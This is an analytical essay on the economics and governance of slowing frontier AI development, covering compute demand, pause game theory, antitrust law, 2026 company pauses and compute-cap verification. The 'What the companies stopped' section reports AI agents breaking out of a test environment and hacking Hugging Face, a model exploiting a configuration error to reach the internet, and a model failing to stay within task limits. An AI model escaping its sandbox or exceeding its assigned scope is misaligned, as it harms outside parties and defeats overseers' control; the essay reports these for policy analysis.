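That reply holds only while companies can buy more chips. Under a cap on chip production, customers and researchers would have to share a fixed stock, and a surge in demand could make it very profitable to move chips from training to serving customers. Strong demand might then slow capability growth, although a company that expected a large advantage from its next model could still put research first.

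Demand also shifts the use of chips from one developer to another. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, built up its data centres rapidly and now rents some of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract is worth up to $120.5 billion and will cost it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The deal gives access to the chips, without adding to their number, to a developer with far more customers and a stronger record of turning compute into models that people buy.

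More compute for development doesn't translate directly into larger training runs, either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on financial documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares. Before the final run, which produces the finished model, companies experiment at several scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. If development takes two-thirds of a company's compute and the final runs take less than half of that, under a third goes directly into the models it sells. The rest of the development compute still contributes, since researchers use it to learn what to do in the final run.

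Some progress needs no new chips. Around September 2024, researchers developed better ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the compute in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It roughly estimates that training would have cost about $22 million instead of $202 million.

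Even if algorithms can do that much, revenue from customers still matters, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require compute. Epoch AI points out that compute for experiments had grown, so the total cost of developing a model didn't necessarily fall. A company with more chips can test more ideas and then use the best ones on a larger scale. With a fixed stock of chips, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly than they do now.

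### The price of standing still

If Anthropic stopped developing new models while its rivals carried on, Claude would work as well as before, but customers could soon get the same quality for much less money. Researchers at MIT FutureTech estimate that the price of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates a faster fall, but it uses the price per token, which can exaggerate the saving because newer models often use many more tokens to solve the same problem.

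Rapidly falling prices are hard on a company with a frozen model. Suppose it sells a billion answers a year at $1 each. If the price falls fivefold in a year, to 20 cents, the company has to sell five billion answers to keep its revenue level. After a second such year, it has to sell 25 billion.

If prices fall, level revenue may not be enough to cover salaries, research and debts. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers. At that rate, an answer sold for $1 would cost 15 cents to produce, and a billion answers would leave $850 million for other expenses. If the price fell to 20 cents and the production cost stayed the same, the company would keep 5 cents per answer and would have to sell 17 billion answers to have the same amount left. At 10 cents, it would lose 5 cents on every answer.

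The company could soften this by using better chips and software to run the old model more cheaply. If its costs fell as fast as prices, five billion answers would again be enough. AI companies regularly make such savings. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. But Opus 5.5 was a new model, and a company that refused to train new models would have to rely on improvements in how it ran the old one.

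Use across the industry as a whole could clearly grow fivefold in a year. Axios reports that usage has been rising faster than the cost of compute has been falling, so total spending keeps going up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can increase the total amount people consume. Narayanan and Kapur accept that falling prices may not harm AI companies for this reason. But a company with an ageing model has no guarantee that the extra use will go to its own product.

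Open-weight models worsen the position of a company that stops improving its models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Such a company might therefore have four to seven months before anyone with enough chips could offer an equally good model without having paid to develop it. It might have somewhat longer if open-weight developers have been learning from its releases, because they would have no new ones to copy.

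Narayanan and Kapur apply a standard result in economics, the Bertrand paradox, to AI models. When several firms sell the same product and can change their prices freely, each has a reason to undercut the others slightly, so the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. At that price, nothing is left to pay for training. They think AI models come unusually close to these conditions. At least three companies make models of similar quality, public tests let customers compare them, and software that works with any provider makes it easy to switch. A developer can escape this price competition for a while by releasing a better model, but then has to do it again. Narayanan and Kapur call this cycle an upgrade treadmill.

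Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of its competitors. He also mentions concerns about how one model retained customers' data, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. OpenAI had also cut its prices. Because the slowdown had several possible causes, it is only modest evidence that customers punish a company for falling behind. The penalty was also mild, since Anthropic's revenue still rose by almost half in three months, and the company was behind only briefly.

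A longer absence from the frontier would probably cost Anthropic more, because its customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. It has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

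If enough customers sign contracts, an AI company will risk less by not improving its models. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* compares AI providers with Google, which kept most of its search users even though they could switch with one click. AI providers are harder to leave, and the paper predicted that the leading companies would keep their customers even when better alternatives appeared.

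Narayanan and Kapur find that customers can easily switch providers today, but they expect AI companies to change this by selling more than access to a model. Their most striking example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and which works somewhat like a colleague. An AI worker that had spent a year with every team in a company would know a lot about how the company operates, and the company would lose that knowledge if it replaced the worker. The provider could then let its model fall a little behind competitors and still keep most of its revenue.

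So competition currently hurts a company that stops improving its models, though it may hurt less in a few years. The harm would also be smaller if all developers had to stop at the same level of capability, but better chips and software would still push prices down.

### Growth without customers

The evidence that demand speeds up capability growth is now fairly strong. Anthropic's spending on compute for development grew about fivefold in a year, and by the end of that year its customers were paying for it. Investors might have supplied the same money if customers had come more slowly, but they were willing to invest because they expected those customers.

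There is also good evidence that capabilities would keep growing without much revenue. They grew quickly in early 2025, when revenue from customers paid for almost none of Anthropic's research. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier and make several of the best open-weight models, even though China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The Chinese case is weaker evidence about how fast the frontier itself would move, though, because followers know that an approach works before they spend anything on it and can study the leader's products.

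AI systems may also begin to drive their own development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the research group METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If that changes, a developer could make rapid progress with the chips it already has, and its progress would depend less on its customers.

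Chips are expensive for now, and a rough calculation shows how long a developer could keep going without customers. Anthropic's compute spending is close to $40 billion a year. If two-thirds of that goes to research and training, the company spends about $27 billion a year on development. With the money from its share sale and private placement, it has roughly $227 billion. That would pay for more than eight years of development at the present level, but Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If development spending grew at that rate, from $27 billion in the first year to $108 billion in the second and $432 billion in the third, the money would run out early in the third year.

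The calculation leaves out salaries and the capacity that Anthropic must pay for even if it doesn't use it, so the real figures would be lower. It still shows that, without customers, a well-funded company could keep improving its models for years but couldn't keep multiplying the compute behind each generation. A fall in demand, whether from a recession, a tax on AI services or a consumer boycott, would slow capability growth considerably but probably wouldn't stop it.

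## When companies will and will not slow down

A company may refuse to pause alone but still welcome a pause that binds everyone. If it stops improving its models while its rivals continue, it soon has an ageing product in a market where prices keep falling and open-weight models are only months behind. It avoids most of this disadvantage if its rivals stop too.

According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay that a pause by one developer would change which company was in front but achieve little else. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop large training runs for six months. The appeal had no means of checking compliance, and no lab paused, although tens of thousands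 of people signed it.

### When waiting pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic's offer implies that the position is more hopeful than that, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if its rivals stopped. Whether a company is in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much it expects an accident to harm it.

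Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year as long as neither pulls ahead. If one races while the other waits, the racer earns $14 billion and the other $2 billion. The company that waits loses more than its rival gains because customers get part of the benefit, through better models and lower prices. Racing also exposes both companies to accidents, lawsuits and emergency regulation. The table shows one company's profit when each company that races raises both companies' expected costs by $2 billion, and when it raises them by $5 billion. All the numbers are illustrative.

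| | Cost $2 billion, rival waits | Cost $2 billion, rival races | Cost $5 billion, rival waits | Cost $5 billion, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | −$3 billion |
| Company races | $12 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | $0 |

When the cost is $2 billion, a company earns more by racing whatever its rival does. Both companies race and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. Trust doesn't help, since a company that is certain its rival will wait can still earn $2 billion more by racing. A penalty of more than $2 billion would remove that temptation. To make a company wait while its rival raced, the penalty would have to be more than $6 billion.

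When the cost is $5 billion, each company does best by copying the other, waiting if its rival waits and racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company should wait only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to wait. At exactly 75 percent, waiting and racing both bring in an expected $6.75 billion.

More rivals make that confidence harder to reach. If a company has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is only 66 percent. Some rivals are Chinese, and a US law wouldn't bind them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That argument holds only while Chinese developers are behind American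 ones.

In this example the dilemma turns into an assurance game once the expected cost passes $4 billion, and above $8 billion a company waits whatever its rival does. But a company may count only the harm that falls on itself. Felstead notes that the worst risks of AI fall largely on people who do no business with these companies. A risk can therefore be intolerable for society while the expected cost to a company is too small to stop it from racing. Some executives do care about the rest of the world, but a company's accounts don't reflect that concern.

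The temptation to cheat can also grow during a pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof attributes this to an overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving while training is stopped, so the first company to resume can make a bigger jump than it could have made at the start. When a short pause ends, capabilities "snap back" part of the way to where they would have been. The post recommends limits that rise slowly over a long period instead of a six-month stop, but acknowledges that a restriction of several years might reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress, and so make the overhang grow more slowly.

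### Who gains from a binding cap

A law that stops every developer removes the penalty for waiting, but it affects some companies more than others. Under a cap on training size, the leading developers reach the limit first, while followers can keep training until they reach it too. The leaders then lose the margin they earned by being ahead. As felipecalerof notes, caps on each company's research compute have a similar effect because they bind only the leaders.

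The leading company should prefer a stop that begins for everyone on the same day, because that keeps it in first place, while a company behind it should prefer a cap set above the computing power it currently uses. The two rules can look equally strict to the public.

Critics of pacing often claim that limits protect the leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies because only established ones could afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's run rate but would take all the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. A training cap could help large followers catch up with the leader while the fixed costs of audits kept small companies out. Lawmakers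 can reduce the burden on small companies by requiring audits only for training runs above a certain size.

For chipmakers, a training cap is fairly mild. They can still sell chips for inference and smaller experiments, though they lose orders from developers who wanted ever larger clusters. The effect of a production cap is harder to judge because it reduces the number of chips sold but raises their price. Suppose a designer sells 100 chips at $30,000 each and pays $7,500 to make each one, roughly Nvidia's gross margin. Its gross profit is $2.25 million. If a cap halves its output, the price has to rise to $52,500 for it to make the same profit. A cap at the current level of production would not reduce its sales at first, and its prices would rise as demand grew. Shareholders who bought shares expecting rapid growth might still lose money.

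Cloud providers have more to gain from a production cap. A provider that rents out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour all year takes in about $1.75 billion. If scarcity doubles the rent, it takes in another $1.75 billion without buying more chips. Providers with long fixed-price contracts would have to wait for them to expire, and their customers would benefit in the meantime. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts, which might be a burden under a training cap, could become very valuable under a production cap if their prices are fixed.

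A training cap would lower the price of existing AI services as trailing companies caught up with the leaders. A production cap would eventually raise prices, and companies that use AI for expensive engineering work could then outbid people who use it to draft emails. Free users would probably be the first to lose access.

AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would make waiting more profitable for developers. Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. Anthropic used about a third of its compute to serve users in the first half of 2026, so it would have roughly twice as much capacity to sell. But if every developer did this at once, prices would fall, reducing the extra revenue.

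### What competition law allows

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without considering any justification.

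Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

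How much risk a company takes depends on the form of the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk here because there is no agreement.
- Developers agree with each other to pause under set conditions. This version has the greatest risk.
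- Developers each sign a contract with one auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- A law requires the tests and the pauses. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the problem largely disappears.

An effective private pause needs commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. In the assurance game above, a company needs to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too, and the documents that would make it that sure would also be especially damaging evidence in court.

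On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could begin work on safety without an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

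*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the case was still at an early stage on 27 October, and that the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to move its part of the dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that the companies agreed to anything that delayed a product, because praising a slower pace isn't the same as promising one. But the suit supports Felstead's point that legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation whether or not the companies would win in court.

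A broad exemption from competition law could let companies use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers official guidance on narrow safety agreements or, best of all, a statute. Competition law is only a minor obstacle to a compute cap that a government imposes by law.

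### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 mostly fits the assurance game. Its safety policy once included a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it offered to pause if others did. Both decisions make sense for a company that fears being the only one to pause.

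On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies released a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Signing required little of them because the statement didn't commit anyone to slow down.

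Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and access comparable to that of its own risk staff, but that further steps would require other companies to take part. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, whose company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right".

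ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

These reactions partly match the companies' commercial interests. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. A stop that preserved the companies' positions would benefit the leader and keep Meta behind. But OpenAI supported the idea even though it had been losing ground to Anthropic, so commercial position doesn't fully explain the reactions. Altman and Amodei immediately promised only to let evaluators in, which doesn't slow development by itself.

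Since then, both companies have moved towards asking for rules that bind everyone. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments before each new training run and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. He also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

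### What the companies stopped

OpenAI halted some of its training twice between July and September, each time after its own AI agents got past restrictions. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It went on selling its existing models and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

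The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It was broader, covering both training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. The company had teams of agents attack its own defences, repaired the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days. The public did not learn that the pause had ended until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported other vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

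Anthropic paused only some of its work in the summer of 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. It continued to sell Claude and released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

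OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the series, and by late November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI some sales, but the company had a newer model on the market less than two months later.

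Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident caused it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved.

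Smaller research projects continue despite the delay, and UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged they will make up for some of the lost time. In the meantime, the chips Anthropic had reserved for pre-training can run experiments or serve customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training begins. It accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it was postponing pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show that they approved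 of it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### Why short pauses don't predict long ones

Companies will stop some training when they discover a serious fault, without waiting for their rivals and even while spending heavily to stay ahead. That is more than many sceptics would have expected after the 2023 letter failed.

But a fault changes a developer's incentives. If its agents have just broken into another company, a developer that keeps training without repairs risks another break-in, lawsuits and tighter regulation. Those risks may be serious enough that it is better off stopping, whatever its rivals do. Once it has fixed the fault, the risks fall and racing may become the better choice again. OpenAI's September pause followed this pattern closely. The company ended the pause when it was satisfied with its repairs, without waiting for its rivals to agree to anything.

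The pauses were also short compared with the lead a company risks losing. If open-weight models are about four months behind, an 11-day pause uses up 9 percent of that lead and a six-week delay about a third. A six-month pause would outlast the lead by two months. The company would also have to keep paying for the capacity it had ordered, while customers with few long-term commitments could move to newer models.

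Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is better evidence that a company will accept a longer delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The sacrifice seems to have been real, but Anthropic had a lead to give up, and postponing a release doesn't stop a company from training the next model. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

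There is also little sign that one company's restraint has slowed the others or the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Google released new models in November while Anthropic was delaying its training run. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, METR was conducting a review that found Anthropic's development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's McCandlish as saying METR thinks the pace could increase further by default.

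Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. An extension of several months while rivals kept training would test a company's willingness to wait much more than any of the training pauses of 2026.

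## Finding and tracking the chips

Anthropic has offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same. To check that a rival is keeping such a promise, inspectors have to know where its chips are. Inspectors who watch every declared data centre can still miss a secret one, and a developer that suspects a rival of running one has a good reason not to slow down.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks. Governments have to keep new chips inside a monitored system, find existing chips that their owners have hidden, and stop the monitored sites from breaking the rules. The third task requires telling a prohibited training run from ordinary work for customers, which is a separate technical problem. The first two determine whether the monitored system contains all the chips that matter.

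If governments keep track of every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts, because the hidden stock can't grow after that. They would have to keep searching if new chips leaked out.

Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the measures in eight proposals by task. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, six include satellite images, five include power records and five include whistleblower protection. Only three would send inspectors into chip factories, and only two would use financial intelligence to trace payments. The proposals focus more on the monitored sites than on the chips that might never reach them.

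### How high the caps are

Four of the eight proposals set a cap: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Runs that need a licence or monitoring | Fastest cluster allowed | Clusters that need a licence or monitoring |
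|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP | Not set | Above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | Above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | Above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

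The first row is less certain than it looks. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, lists 10^25 FLOP as a prohibition, but the earlier paper gives it only as an example of a level that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest and would be much easier to enforce. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Even 100 H100s could reach 10^24 in nine and a half months. A government that enforces the lowest cap therefore has to find clusters of about 100 chips, while one that enforces the highest can concentrate on clusters approaching 100,000. However, the highest cap also lets developers legally train much stronger models.

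Koopmanschap and Barten find no measures for detecting hidden chips in either Aguirre's proposal or *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. This gap is a smaller problem for Aguirre's proposal because its cap is high enough that a violator would need a very large and conspicuous cluster.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty, article by article. The United States and China would lead it and form its first Executive Council, which could make new decisions only if both agreed. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

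Anyone could do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission, which takes sixteen H100s about a week. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

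Some existing models are already over the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train one further. Without that rule, a developer could take a strong old model and improve it while staying under the main limit.

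The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities would affect almost no individuals, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners who had to move a larger cluster into someone else's facility could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit in its territory, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

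An appendix gives a more gradual timetable. Governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding those between 16 and 100 would take about two years, so the treaty's 120-day deadline seems optimistic.

Treaty members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent even between members, because a country could build a chip industry under the treaty and then leave. The council could also limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. For a country whose companies depend on AI, access to chips would be a strong commercial reason to join.

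Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block inspections on its own territory. Both would still use their own intelligence agencies, and blocking an inspection would look very suspicious. If a country persisted in a violation, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI hardware.

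The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms and chips. This restriction is probably its most contentious part, and the case for it depends on how quickly a fixed cap on computing power loses its effect.

### Following new chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate the leading AI chips at fewer than 20. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most of these chips. TSMC also makes phone processors, but inspectors could recognise finished AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

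The manufacturer would give each chip a serial number and report it to an international registry. Every later holder, from the packaging plant to the data centre, would record when the chip arrived and where it went next. Inspectors would compare these entries with factory output logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large buyers. If a plant made 10,000 chips and data centres registered only 9,700, the inspectors would know that 300 were missing and who had last signed for them.

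This works only if the factory reports its output honestly. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees inside the plants. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent, since it allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a plant, and in some cases x-ray them.

A government might also try to build a secret chip factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes tracking the equipment and materials such a factory needs, including lithography machines and their patterned masks, ultra-pure gases and packaging tools. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible today. It would become more feasible if older, simpler chips were enough to break the rules, but they expect hidden clusters to become impossible to find well before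 hidden factories do.

Payments for chips also leave records. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million, and a private buyer would probably need lenders, insurers and a builder. Some of these firms already check where the hardware goes. The lenders behind one of Anthropic's chip deals, for example, release money only as the equipment arrives. Commercial finance helps an inspector because lenders want to know that their collateral exists. A government that pays from a secret budget leaves fewer records.

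Once chips reach a data centre, inspectors can visit, count a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody removes the chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

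The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a capable intelligence agency, and they estimated in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. Inspectors could start work much sooner, but they would need physical access.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips would remain feasible under a low cap because the system follows each chip individually. Theft in transit would matter more, since a thief would need fewer chips to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already moved 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

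Commercial and legal barriers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, could stop a scheme before any technical limit did. Nvidia and its rivals would have to reveal how much they sell and to whom. Cloud companies competing to open new capacity would have to wait for permission to move chips. A halt to production, the last resort, would be the simplest measure to carry out but would cost Nvidia most of its revenue.

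### Looking for hidden chips

Sales records can show roughly how many chips are missing before anyone looks at satellite images. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that designers had shipped, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the others belonged to small known owners or unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is far too high to be reassuring.

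Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities that hold only 15 percent of the chips. It was never meant to include every site, and a government with legal powers could find many more, but the catalogue shows that public information about the chips' locations is far from complete.

Satellites can find large sites mainly because the chips produce so much heat that they need cooling equipment visible from above. This equipment is less distinctive at smaller sites.

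| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How well it blends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Poorly, because buildings of this size rarely have such equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Well, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same ones |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost completely, because the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

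A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents does not look unusual, since 43 percent of all US commercial buildings have air-conditioning units like the ones it would use.

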